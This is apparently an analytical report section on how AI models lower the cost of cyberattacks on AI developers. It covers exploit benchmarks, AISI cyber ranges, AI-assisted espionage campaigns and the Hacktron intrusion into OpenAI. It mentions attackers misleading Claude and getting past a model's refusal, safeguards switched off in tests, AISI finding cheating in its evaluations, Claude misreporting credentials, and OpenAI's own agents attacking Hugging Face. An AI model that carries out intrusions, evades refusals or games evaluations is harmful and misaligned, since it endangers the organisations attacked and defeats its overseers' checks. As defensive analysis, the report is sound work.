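| State espionage groups | 12 | 3 | 15 |
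| Financially motivated groups (confirmed or likely) | 9 | Included | 9 |

This was the first year in which Google attributed more zero-days to surveillance vendors than to state espionage groups. Google's figure for vendors includes use by their customers, who are mostly governments, so the vendors' lead doesn't mean that states have fallen behind. If all the customers were governments, 33 of the 42 zero-days (79 per cent) would have served a state, either directly or through a vendor. A state no longer needs its own exploit developers to be in this group.

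Vendors concentrate their zero-days on phones and browsers. Just over half of the zero-days that Google attributed to state espionage groups were in security products and devices at the edge of networks, while criminals mostly favoured business software. The nine criminal zero-days may therefore threaten an AI developer's corporate network more than the vendors' eighteen, which are a greater threat to the phones of its engineers and executives.

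Chinese groups accounted for at least ten of the zero-days in 2025, or at least two-thirds of the total for state groups, compared with five in 2024 and 12 in 2023. Google attributed five zero-days to North Korea in 2024 and none in 2025.

#### What attribution can show

When Google attributes a zero-day to a group, it has evidence that the group used the flaw before the patch came out, which is good evidence that the group could get an exploit and use it. If a group has done this repeatedly, as FIN11 has, its success clearly wasn't a single stroke of luck.

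A group's use of a zero-day isn't evidence that the group found the flaw or wrote the exploit. Google describes Intellexa, a surveillance vendor, as a prolific buyer as well as user of zero-days. Use also doesn't show that the group was the first or only user. In July 2025, while UNC2165 was exploiting one such flaw, at least one other group was using it too. If investigators had looked at the other group's victims first, they might have credited that group with discovering the flaw.

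The numbers are also counts of flaws rather than operations. A phone exploit chain may use three or more flaws to get into one person's phone, while the attackers who targeted Oracle's software used one or two flaws against many companies. In principle, 15 zero-days could come from five exploit chains, and nine could come from nine campaigns. Attackers of well-protected products therefore rank higher by number of zero-days than they would by number of operations.

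Of the 90 zero-days, 48 have no attribution, which is more than enough to change the order of the table. The missing attributions also make the annual changes hard to interpret. North Korea is unlikely to have lost the ability to use zero-days in one year, and may have been responsible for some of the 48 or for others that nobody detected.

Differences in how well attackers hide can also distort the ranking. Suppose, for illustration, that investigators catch and attribute one in three of the zero-days used by vendors and one in ten of those used by states. The 18 attributed to vendors would then represent 54, and the 15 attributed to states would represent 150. The American preference for stealth that DeSombre Bernsen described would make China look more active than the United States in a count like Google's, even if both used the same number of zero-days.

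Google recorded 14 zero-days in devices at the edge of networks, a category that matters to AI developers. It thinks the true number is higher because these devices are hard to monitor.

### Would vendors or criminals attack an AI developer?

Intent is the easier thing to assess for the leading states. Dean polled security professionals at AI security workshops, and they agreed strongly that some state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. People who attend such workshops are more worried than most, but a state that steals source code from technology companies has no obvious reason to spare the most valuable ones. Vendors and criminals have less obvious motives.

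A surveillance vendor has little reason to steal model weights for its own use. It could use a stolen model to look for software flaws to exploit, free of the developer's restrictions, but it would have to run the model in secret, keep stealing newer versions and rely on its staff to keep quiet. It would also risk prosecution and losing customers that value good relations with the US government. Licensing a model or using a freely available one would give it much of the benefit at far less risk.

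A government that has bought phone spyware to follow dissidents can use it on an AI engineer instead, without a new contract or a new exploit, and the vendor may never learn of it. This is probably the most realistic way a surveillance vendor would contribute to an attack on an AI developer. Besides login codes, the engineer's phone might contain travel plans and material for blackmail.

Criminals would find it hard to make money from stolen model weights. The developer still has its own copy, so the thief can only demand payment for not releasing them, and can't prove that every other copy is gone. Few buyers could run a frontier model at scale, fewer would trust the seller, and the price would drop with each new release. Customer data and stolen passwords are smaller and sell on an established market. A ransomware group could also lock the systems that serve customers, which would cost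 the developer revenue every hour. A group that gets into an AI developer will probably try one of these options before it looks for weights.

Criminal groups that work for a client are an exception to this argument. Charrier and colleagues describe UNC4895, a Russian group that has carried out both espionage and crimes for profit, and that used two zero-days in 2024. A group like this wouldn't need to find a buyer for stolen weights, because its client would have asked for them. It could also expect some protection in its home country. The attack would look like OC3 to the developer, but the client could supply exploits, intelligence about staff and somewhere to run the model.

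Criminals might also unintentionally help a state by selling stolen access. A thief who steals an engineer's password along with ten thousand others may sell it for a few dollars without noticing where the engineer works. An intelligence service that does notice could buy the password and start its operation with a working login instead of an exploit.

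## How far AI systems have lowered the cost

Before AI systems could help much, an expert needed about a month to produce a working exploit, and a careful intrusion could occupy a small team for much longer. AI systems can now do a large part of both jobs for the price of the computing power. The savings are greatest, and best documented, in finding flaws and writing exploits. Tests on simulated networks show that AI models can also carry out the later stages of an intrusion, but there is hardly any evidence that they make it cheaper to stay undetected.

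### Finding flaws

Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which announced its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and at first gave it only to selected companies and open-source developers. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests. The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model rated each file by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw, and separate copies of the model then searched the files, starting with the highest-rated. Another copy checked their reports and discarded the trivial ones.

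A thousand such runs on OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, cost under $20,000. They found a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash machines remotely, along with several dozen other findings. If "several dozen" means about 40, each finding cost roughly $500. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so the real cost is that of all thousand runs. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a video program that researchers have tested thoroughly, cost about $10,000 and found a 16-year-old flaw and several others.

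An exploit developer earning $500,000 a year makes $20,000 in about two weeks. We can't say how long a person would have needed to make the same findings, because RAND's study of human exploit developers didn't measure how long they spent searching for flaws. But people had been reading and testing both programs for well over a decade without reporting these two flaws.

Neither flaw would get an attacker into a company, because the first only crashes machines and Carlini and colleagues thought the second would be hard to exploit. Useful flaws were rare in a broader test, in which Anthropic ran the model once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects. The model produced 595 crashes of the two mildest kinds but gained full control of the program in only ten cases, or about one run in 700. An attacker who needs a flaw in one particular product may therefore have to pay for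 many runs, though at about $20 each that is affordable.

Anthropic says the model found flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and thousands of serious flaws in all. Security contractors checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 per cent of cases. Outsiders couldn't check most of the claims, because more than 99 per cent of the flaws were still unpatched when Anthropic published its results. Anthropic sells AI models, so it has something to gain from impressive results.

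These claims have some outside support. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI testing company Irregular, reports that the OpenAI model found and exploited several zero-days its predecessor had missed, some of them in widely used software and mobile systems. More than 100 security experts and executives told the US government that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", according to The Siasat Daily. If they are right, restricting one company's model would not return attack costs to their earlier level.

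The gateways and other network devices that matter for an attack on an AI developer are often closed-source, which used to add weeks of tedious work. Mythos Preview can reconstruct plausible source code from a compiled program and then search it for flaws. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar ability in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Digital Today reports that the model took about ten minutes to complete a reverse-engineering task that AISI thought might take an expert 12 hours. The attacker still has to learn which products the developer uses and get copies to test.

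### Writing exploits

The improvement from one model to the next was even greater in writing exploits than in finding flaws. Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, had found flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, but it turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181. (These exploits attack one component, so an intruder would normally need another exploit to escape the browser's sandbox.)

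In another experiment, they gave the model a list of 100 known flaws in Linux, the operating system that most servers run. It picked 40 that looked usable and wrote successful exploits for more than half of them, each of which gives an ordinary user of a machine full control over it. One exploit took half a day and cost under $1,000. The private research group in RAND's study took a median of 22 days per exploit, or about $30,000 in labour, so the model was roughly 44 times as fast, at no more than a thirtieth of the cost.

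That comparison is too favourable to the model. Anthropic chose this exploit to show what the model could do, and the model started from a public report of the flaw. The exploit also depends on a permission that most hardened machines don't give to ordinary users. RAND's median covers all kinds of exploits that the group had got fully working. But even a tenfold saving would cut the labour cost of a typical exploit to about $3,000, which almost any attacker could afford.

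The model can also chain exploits together, which used to be a large part of the work of attacking a well-protected product. In nearly a dozen cases, it combined two to four flaws to take over a Linux machine. According to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), this ability to build complete attack chains worried Anthropic most in its internal tests and was one of the main reasons for the limited release.

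Exploits used to be expensive because expert developers were scarce. Anthropic engineers who were not exploit specialists and had no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. They were not typical beginners, though, because they worked at an AI developer.

In one test, the model found a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system and wrote an exploit that gives anyone on the internet full control of an affected server. Nobody helped it after the first request. However, the flaw was unusually easy to exploit because the defences that normally stop such attacks did not apply to that part of the code.

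The model sometimes failed where the defences did apply. It found flaws in Linux that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had failed to exploit any of them remotely. It also found a flaw in software that isolates virtual machines from each other, but couldn't turn it into a working exploit.

Carlini and colleagues distinguish defences that make an attack impossible unless the attacker finds another flaw from those that only make it tedious. Tedium used to be a good deterrent, because experts are expensive and get bored. A model can work through the tedious steps quickly, and many copies can run at once, so defences that rely on tedium are now less effective. An AI developer that counts on attackers giving up should reconsider which kind of defence it has.

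N-days may become a bigger problem than zero-days for most companies. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, consider them in some ways more dangerous. If a model needs half a day to write an exploit from the patch, a company that installs patches after a week is exposed for six and a half days. When that work took an expert three weeks, the same company would have installed the patch before the exploit existed.

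### Running an intrusion in a simulated network

AISI tests the later stages of an intrusion on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. In a range called The Last Ones, the attacker has to complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, across about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

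At a success rate of 30 per cent, an attacker would need 3.3 attempts on average. AISI paid about $85 per attempt for Opus 4.6 with the same limit on the amount of text processed. Even if Mythos Preview cost ten times as much, a complete takeover would cost less than $3,000 on average. An expert on $150,000 a year earns about $1,500 in 20 hours, so the model might not save any money on a single small network. Its advantage is that an attacker can start a hundred copies immediately without recruiting anyone.

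The Last Ones is an easy target in important ways. The model starts with access to the network, faces no defenders or defensive software, and isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. On another range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment, the model got stuck before reaching that equipment.

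AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research and has separate corporate, management and research systems. An American security company helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its defences. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no route that its designers left open on purpose. The attacker has to gain administrator control over the research systems, which is roughly the access that someone stealing model weights would want.

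AISI published the results in December 2026. The times and costs below are from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, and the number of runs is from Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*:

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
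| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No success | No success |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in twelve attempts is far more consistent than Mythos Preview's three in ten on an easier network eight months earlier. It doesn't prove that the model always succeeds, since a model that succeeds 78 per cent of the time would still produce such a streak about one time in twenty (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05).

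AISI attached many caveats to this result. It had switched off the models' safeguards, which normally make them refuse such work. The machines ran automatic protection software, but there was no security team, and no person or AI system responded to alerts. AISI had also turned off a set of Windows protections, including one for stored credentials, because they didn't work well in the simulation. The machines' patches dated from before September 2026.

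A misconfigured router also helped the models by letting them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. They had no login credentials, but they effectively started with access that AISI had meant them to gain themselves. The test therefore provides little evidence about the cost of gaining initial access, and AISI plans to correct the mistake in the next version.

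The network was also small and had no internet connection during the tests. It was entirely on the company's own premises, whereas most real companies use cloud services to manage logins. The models only had to recover one administrator's credential, not find a particular file or copy a terabyte of data off the network.

Some of the differences made the test harder than a real attack. The simulated company had no careless users or forgotten old systems, which give intruders more ways in, and the NCSC thought it might be more secure than many real networks, Infosecurity Magazine reports. AISI thinks the models could do better with larger budgets, better supporting software or a person to guide them. It didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, although most real attackers would use them that way.

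Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. He also warned that the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. Both judgements seem fair. An AI developer with such a team can take some reassurance from the second, provided the team monitors alerts around the clock.

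Solved tests need checking for another reason. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. A model that gets the answer from a mistake in the test may not have the skill that the test was supposed to measure. (A real attacker would be happy to use such a mistake, of course.)

### What attackers have done with AI

In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group was using its Claude models to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the group as sponsored by the Chinese state and calls it GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, so even if that means five, only about one target in six was breached.

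Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, which would let one operator do the work of five to ten people. In one typical sequence, Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, and the operator took two to ten minutes to review the findings and approve the attack. Claude also moved through networks with stolen credentials, sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service, and recorded its progress so that another operator could take over.

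People still chose the targets, built the system that coordinated the AI agents, and misled Claude about the purpose of the work. They also decided when to move from reconnaissance to attack, whether to use stolen credentials, and what data to take. Claude sometimes claimed to have credentials that didn't work, or presented public information as an important discovery, so somebody had to check its results. The group mostly used free security tools instead of custom malware, which saved it much of the usual development cost.

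Anthropic estimated these percentages from its own records, which wouldn't include work the operators did elsewhere, such as choosing targets or using what they stole, so humans probably did more than 10 to 20 per cent of the work in the whole campaign. The campaign used models that are now more than a year old, so its success rate is a poor guide to what a similar group could achieve today.

In May 2026 Google reported the first AI-developed zero-day that it had found in use. We can't infer from one case how common such exploits are, and there may have been earlier ones that nobody recognised, because it isn't always possible to tell from an exploit whether an AI wrote it. But the case confirms that attackers can use AI to develop zero-days, as Anthropic's model did in the laboratory.

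A third case became public in August 2026, when Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs said that hackers had combined manual work with AI agents to attack government agencies the month before (The Straits Times, *Taiwan says it was targeted in AI-driven hacking campaign in July*). The day before the ministry's statement, the Israeli security company Dream had described what appears to be the same campaign. Dream said that a team of agents extracted passwords, stole personnel records from the justice ministry and searched the nuclear safety agency for vulnerabilities, all within four days. Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) gives the Financial Times' figures of 85 accounts and more than 2,500 personnel records.

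Dream recovered the attackers' workspace, which held about 1,400 files, and could see how they divided the work. SecurityBrief Asia reports that different agents had different tasks and access routes. The ministry said that the agents quickly combined several techniques and used backup and test systems to reach other systems. Backup and test systems often get less attention than those a company uses every day, and AI developers have many of them.

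Reports of this attack differ on how much of it people did. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* claims more autonomy in its title than the ministry did, which described a mixture of manual and automated work. Cris Thomas, a security researcher quoted by The Straits Times, pointed out that somebody had to choose whom to attack. Dream sells security to governments and benefits from alarming findings. The ministry is the better source on this point, although it didn't say how the work was split.

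Many people suspect China, but there is little public evidence. The main evidence is simplified Chinese text in the workspace. Mainland China uses that script, but anyone could use or plant it. Neither Taiwan nor Dream has confirmed where the attackers came from.

### Staying unnoticed

Nobody has published a measurement showing that AI lowers the cost of hiding an intrusion. AISI's ranges do not penalize a model for conspicuous activity, and GTG-1002's activity was conspicuous. At the operation's peak, Claude made several requests per second, a pace that no human could match and that defenders can look for. Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually exposed the group.

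Lawfare's *AI-Powered Espionage Will Favor China* argues that AI mostly helps attackers who care more about hacking as many targets as possible than about staying hidden, and predicts that Western governments will keep working slowly. Both claims fit China's tolerance for being caught and the American preference for stealth.

Speed can partly replace stealth, though. A model that takes over a network in 15 hours would finish long before the 14 days that defenders typically need to detect an intruder. But an attacker who wants model weights also has to copy them out of the network. Copying a terabyte in 15 hours means sending about 18 megabytes per second, which should set off an alarm at any developer that monitors its outgoing traffic. The attacker could copy more slowly after the takeover, but would then have to stay hidden for weeks.

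Using a commercial model also gives attackers another way to be caught, because the company that runs it can see their requests. Anthropic banned GTG-1002's accounts as it found them over ten days, and warned the victims. Newer models also refuse more requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of test requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This was OpenAI's own test, and real attackers may be more inventive than the people who wrote it. Still, the $168 price of a Zero Energy run was for a model with its safeguards off, which very few attackers can get from OpenAI.

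### Did Mythos break into classified systems?

Senator Mark Warner told a Senate committee on 11 June 2026 that, according to the head of the National Security Agency, Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. If this were literally true, an AI developer could hardly expect its own defences to do better than those of American intelligence.

A US official later gave the Associated Press a more modest account, which The Siasat Daily carried. The official said Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos on highly secure government systems and the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but this didn't mean it had been able to exploit them in that time. The National Security Agency and Anthropic declined to comment.

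A model that can find flaws can't necessarily use them to break in. In tests by Carlini and colleagues, the model found remote flaws in Linux but couldn't exploit any of them. Neither Warner nor the official said how much access the testers had given the model. Classified systems are usually cut off from the internet, and RAND's experts gave even a routine operation by a leading state only a 20 to 40 per cent chance of making useful progress against an isolated network. If the testers put Mythos inside the network, it didn't have to overcome that isolation.

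Both accounts have weaknesses. Warner was repeating what someone else had told him, and the official was anonymous and might have wanted to calm people. The official also didn't say that the model had later failed to exploit the flaws. But both accounts agree that Mythos found flaws in some of the country's best-protected systems within hours, and an assessment of an AI developer shouldn't assume more than that. Even this is serious, because experts had presumably reviewed those systems many times before.

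### What weaker attackers gain

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and remove its safeguards. Nobody can monitor what they do with it or take it back. Safeguards on commercial models can therefore keep a new ability away from most attackers roughly until open-weight models catch up with the best commercial ones.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag between frontier and open-weight models at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model AISI had tested, matched commercial models from four months earlier on short tasks that each test a particular skill. On The Last Ones, a cyber range, it got about as far as a model from nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the range comparison weaker because it had fewer ranges than short tasks to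 test models on.

Open-weight models were also cheaper to run. A full-length attempt at a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far on The Last Ones, so its low price there doesn't mean much. On the short tasks that both models always solved, however, it cost 28 cents per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. (These are advertised prices, and an attacker who runs the model privately would have to pay for suitable hardware.)

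Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, so with a lag of 4 to 7 months, an open-weight equivalent would have appeared between August and November. AISI warned against this kind of forecast because open-weight developers might not replicate such a large jump. In July, AISI and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model, trailed the leading US models on cyber tasks. Haigh of the NCSC nevertheless expects open-weight models to match the Astra models' cyber abilities during 2027.

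The weakest attackers would gain the most from lower costs. At $168 per attack, an OC1 attacker with $1,000 could pay for five attacks like those on Zero Energy, and an OC2 attacker with $10,000 could pay for 59. A state already has the experts, so it mainly gains the ability to attack more targets at once.

AI systems don't give an amateur the capabilities of a state. The Astra models needed a starting position inside the network, and no defenders were trying to remove them. An amateur also has no agents who could get hired at an AI developer, no access to suppliers, and no experience of telling real findings from invented ones. RAND's lower grades now understate what amateurs can do with software, but are probably still about right for their other capabilities.

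In a campaign against web servers in late 2026, an attacker stole more than 50,000 passwords, keys and other secrets from over 400 organisations (Cimpanu, 2026, *AI-powered campaign steals 50k secrets from 400 orgs*). The attacker exploited a flaw that had been public for about a year, so the campaign didn't need a zero-day. The attacker used six AI tools, each for a particular job, and automatically checked which of the stolen credentials still worked. These included credentials for AI services and source code repositories.

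### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to find thousands of zero-days and then, through Project Glasswing, gave the model to companies that maintain important software. Governments have benefited too. *When AI leaves the lab*, a British government account of trials on its own systems, describes a flaw in an automated software process that would have let an outsider run code and possibly steal the keys the process used. AI developers run many automated systems and could easily make the same kind of mistake.

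Finding flaws faster should also shorten the life of attackers' existing exploits. If AI searches raised the share of exploits that stop working each year from about 13.5 per cent to a hypothetical 50 per cent, the chance that a chain of three survives the year would fall from 65 to 12.5 per cent. A state with a large stock would then have to spend much more to maintain it. An attacker who can produce a new exploit for $1,000 would be less affected.

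Software flaws take longer to fix than to find. When Anthropic published its results in April, the makers of the affected software had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the potential vulnerabilities it had found. People have to check each serious report, write a fix that doesn't break anything else and persuade users to install it. Attackers can also learn from each published patch where a flaw was, so releasing many patches may temporarily increase the danger to companies that install them slowly.

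Carlini and colleagues expect a difficult period at first, but they expect defenders to have the advantage in the long run, as they did with fuzzing, because software makers can use the models to remove flaws before release. This forecast is plausible for companies that write and update their own software. It is less reassuring about the network devices through which many intruders get in, because their owners often can't monitor them and hesitate to switch them off for an update.

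Defenders can also lose access to the best models. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, and the company disabled those models for all customers to comply. The security experts who wrote to the government about Mythos argued that this took good tools away from defenders while their adversaries continued to improve. An attacker who has downloaded an open-weight model can't lose access to it this way.

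For now, the NCSC advises organisations to patch within hours instead of days, take systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, and watch continuously for intruders. Haigh acknowledged that none of this is new. He also advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

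## Intrusions into AI developers so far

The best public measure of what it costs to break into a real AI developer comes from an intrusion into OpenAI in July 2026. Three researchers at Hacktron, a small security company, took over OpenAI employees' accounts and reached an internal code repository in less than 72 hours. They have published their timeline and costs, and OpenAI has confirmed the two weaknesses they used. The other known cases are less well documented, and tests on simulated networks give only a rough idea of the cost.

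### From a discussion forum to OpenAI's code

OpenAI's community forum runs on software from another company, Discourse, which also hosts it. Members can sign in with their OpenAI accounts. The researchers suspected that anyone who controlled the forum could use this login to get into other OpenAI services, so they looked for a way to take over the forum. Their own account, Hacktron's *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), gives these dates:

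| Date | Events |
|---|---|
| 23 July | The researchers study how the forum software handles uploaded images, and Claude Opus 4.8 finds a flaw |
| 24 July | Opus 4.8 writes an exploit that works only with a standard memory protection switched off; Anthropic releases Opus 5 that evening |
| 25 July | An exploit written with Opus 5 works on OpenAI's forum; the researchers reach the code repository and report what they found; OpenAI confirms its fix |
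| 27 July | Discourse has a fix ready |

Some of the forum's members were OpenAI employees, and at least one of them had connected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to the company's code. To prove they had got in, the researchers told this employee's Codex to suggest a harmless change to that code, and then stopped. OpenAI confirmed its fix about 14 hours after the researchers' first report and later paid them $6,500.

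The flaw in the forum was a memory error in a library (a ready-made component) that processes images. The library's developers had changed the faulty code the year before, but they hadn't labelled the change as a security fix, and the flaw had no entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The forum software still included an older version of the library. The flaw was technically an n-day, since a fix existed, but a company that promptly installed every announced security update would have remained exposed. Claude found the flaw by checking which fixes were missing from the installed version, a tedious kind of comparison that AI models do cheaply.

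OpenAI was responsible for the other weakness. When a member signed in, the forum received a token that also worked for ChatGPT and Codex. Hacktron says that a break-in at any other service using the same login would have given access to the same accounts. Issuing such broad tokens was probably the more serious mistake, because it turned a break-in at a supplier into a break-in at OpenAI. OpenAI has since narrowed what these tokens permit and revoked the affected ones.

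Access to a developer's code doesn't by itself give access to its weights. According to a Wall Street Journal report, carried by Mint as *Hackers used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI*, people familiar with OpenAI's systems said the repository holds many of the company's algorithmic secrets but probably not its weights. A thief with the researchers' access could have gone after those secrets immediately. To get the weights, the thief would still have needed an account with access to the machines that hold them, and a way to copy a terabyte out unnoticed. The code might have helped the thief get such an account, for example by showing how those machines are organised, but the researchers didn't try this.

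Accounts differ on how much the researchers read. Hacktron says it demonstrated its access without looking at internal code. The Journal says the researchers could read files in the repository, and OpenAI's review found "limited reads" of code changes and metadata (information about the files). These statements are compatible if Codex had to read parts of the repository to suggest a change. Nobody has claimed that the researchers copied the code.

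Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts* differs from Hacktron's account on two other points. It says 72 hours passed between the first finding and the full resolution, but in Hacktron's account the 72 hours end when the researchers reached the repository. It also says the researchers were working under OpenAI's bug bounty programme. They reported their findings through the programme, but OpenAI says its rules explicitly excluded tests on the forum and the $6,500 was only for the flaw on OpenAI's side. Sources also disagree slightly about when Discourse fixed the problem. Discourse told the Journal that the fix was made on 25 July, but it may have protected the forums it hosts first and finished the general fix two days later.

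### What the intrusion cost

Hacktron spent less than $3,000 on AI tokens over a two-month project in which its researchers used flaws in one image library against OpenAI, Slack, Meta and others. The OpenAI intrusion presumably cost much less. The researchers say it took an agent a few days and people only a few hours.

Labour costs much more than tokens in a project like this. Assuming each person earns $500,000 a year, the pay of a top exploit developer, three people cost $250,000 over two months, and the tokens add about 1 per cent. If all three had worked full time on the OpenAI intrusion for three days, their labour would have cost about $18,000, or a few thousand dollars at most if they had worked for only a few hours.

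Mohan Pedhapati, one of the researchers, estimated that the same intrusion would have taken him two to three months without AI, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. That is about 42 to 63 working days, whereas the actual intrusion took three people three days, or at most nine working days in total. If his estimate is right, AI reduced the labour by a factor of at least five to seven. He was guessing about work he didn't do, and his company sells AI-assisted security research, but the day-by-day record partly supports him. After Opus 4.8 had failed in several sessions to get past the memory protection, Opus 5 produced a working exploit for one of the researchers' own computers within three hours.

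The cost of this intrusion is still a poor guide to what a thief would pay. The researchers already knew much about OpenAI's services when the 72 hours began, and they had examined Discourse's software before. They didn't have to hide who they were or stay in the network. They also had a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic reserves for approved security professionals. Opus 5 refused to help with one step, but this didn't stop them. The researchers are also unusually skilled. Pedhapati says that he and his colleagues have hacked Apple, Google and Microsoft Teams too. Hacktron acknowledges that expert guidance remained important.

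The later part of the project suggests the result wasn't a fluke. Hacktron's *HEIF Heist* (2026), a summary of the whole project, says it took one to three days to get from a first test of a company's upload page to running code on its servers. Some attempts succeeded only after thousands of uploads. The summary names four researchers, one more than the account of the OpenAI intrusion. Pedhapati thinks he could repeat the OpenAI intrusion in less than a day with the models released since July.

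Few of the targets seem to have noticed these attacks. Hacktron knows of only one company, Shopify, that detected them, although the researchers repeatedly crashed their targets' image software. Other companies may have noticed and said nothing. But OpenAI apparently learned of the intrusion from the report the researchers filed the same morning, which a malicious attacker would not have sent.

The bounty would pay one such researcher for about three days. OpenAI had contractual and legal reasons not to reward an attack on another company's servers, but researchers with fewer scruples than Hacktron's could probably have sold their findings for more elsewhere. As early as 2019, brokers were offering up to $500,000 for an exploit against a common web server, and a way into an AI developer's code might well be worth more to some buyers.

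OpenAI has spent far more on its response than the researchers spent on the attack. After this case and the attack by its own AI agents on Hugging Face earlier that month, it took a quarter of its production engineers off their projects and assigned them to defence. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said that they "found a number of serious issues" and fixed them. This means that Hacktron's route was not the only one open in July.

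### The 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal forum

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology from employees' discussions of their work. The hacker didn't reach the systems on which OpenAI builds and stores its models.

OpenAI executives told staff about the breach in April 2023 but didn't inform the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker had taken no customer data and was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. Press accounts don't explain how the hacker got in or how OpenAI noticed. OpenAI's view of who was responsible is hard to check because the company didn't ask the authorities to investigate. An intelligence service could have hired a private individual or posed as one.

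Digital Trends, which summarised the Times' report, adds that Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI employee, had warned that the intelligence services of adversaries such as China might be able to access the company's systems. OpenAI later dismissed him and said the dismissal was unrelated to his memo on the subject.

The loss may have been considerable even though it involved no large files. Researchers' internal discussions tend to cover what failed as well as what worked, and a rival could save a lot of computing power by not repeating the failures. Nobody outside the company knows whether these discussions were that useful.

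### Linwei Ding and Google

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 as a software engineer for its AI supercomputers, so he could get confidential files without breaking in. He uploaded them to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the files described Google's AI chips, the networking equipment that connects them and the software that makes thousands of them work as one machine. A competitor could use this knowledge to train models more cheaply, but the files included no model weights.

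Reports differ widely on how much the former Google engineer took, mainly because they count different things. Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* reports that prosecutors first cited more than 500 files, and a later indictment more than 1,000, with evidence covering over 2,000 pages. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) cites an earlier Reuters report of about 14,000 pages, of which 105 contained trade secrets. If that is right, less than 1 per cent of the pages he took contained trade secrets.

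None of these quantities would stand out in a company's network traffic. A thousand files in just under a year is about three a day. If each page is 100 kilobytes, 14,000 pages come to 1.4 gigabytes.

Ding was meanwhile looking for business in China. A young company there, Rongshu, offered to make him its chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded another, Zhisuan, which proposed to build systems for training large AI models. In one document, Zhisuan claimed experience with Google's computing platform and said it only needed to replicate and upgrade that platform, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. While Ding was in China promoting Zhisuan, an intern used his Google badge to make him appear to be at the office.

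Google was slow to discover the theft. According to the original indictment, it questioned Ding in December 2023 about some newer uploads, and he assured the company in writing that he had deleted the files. Google found the earlier uploads only after it learned that he had presented himself as the head of Zhisuan at an investor event in Beijing. If he had stayed away, he might have left the company with everything he had taken.

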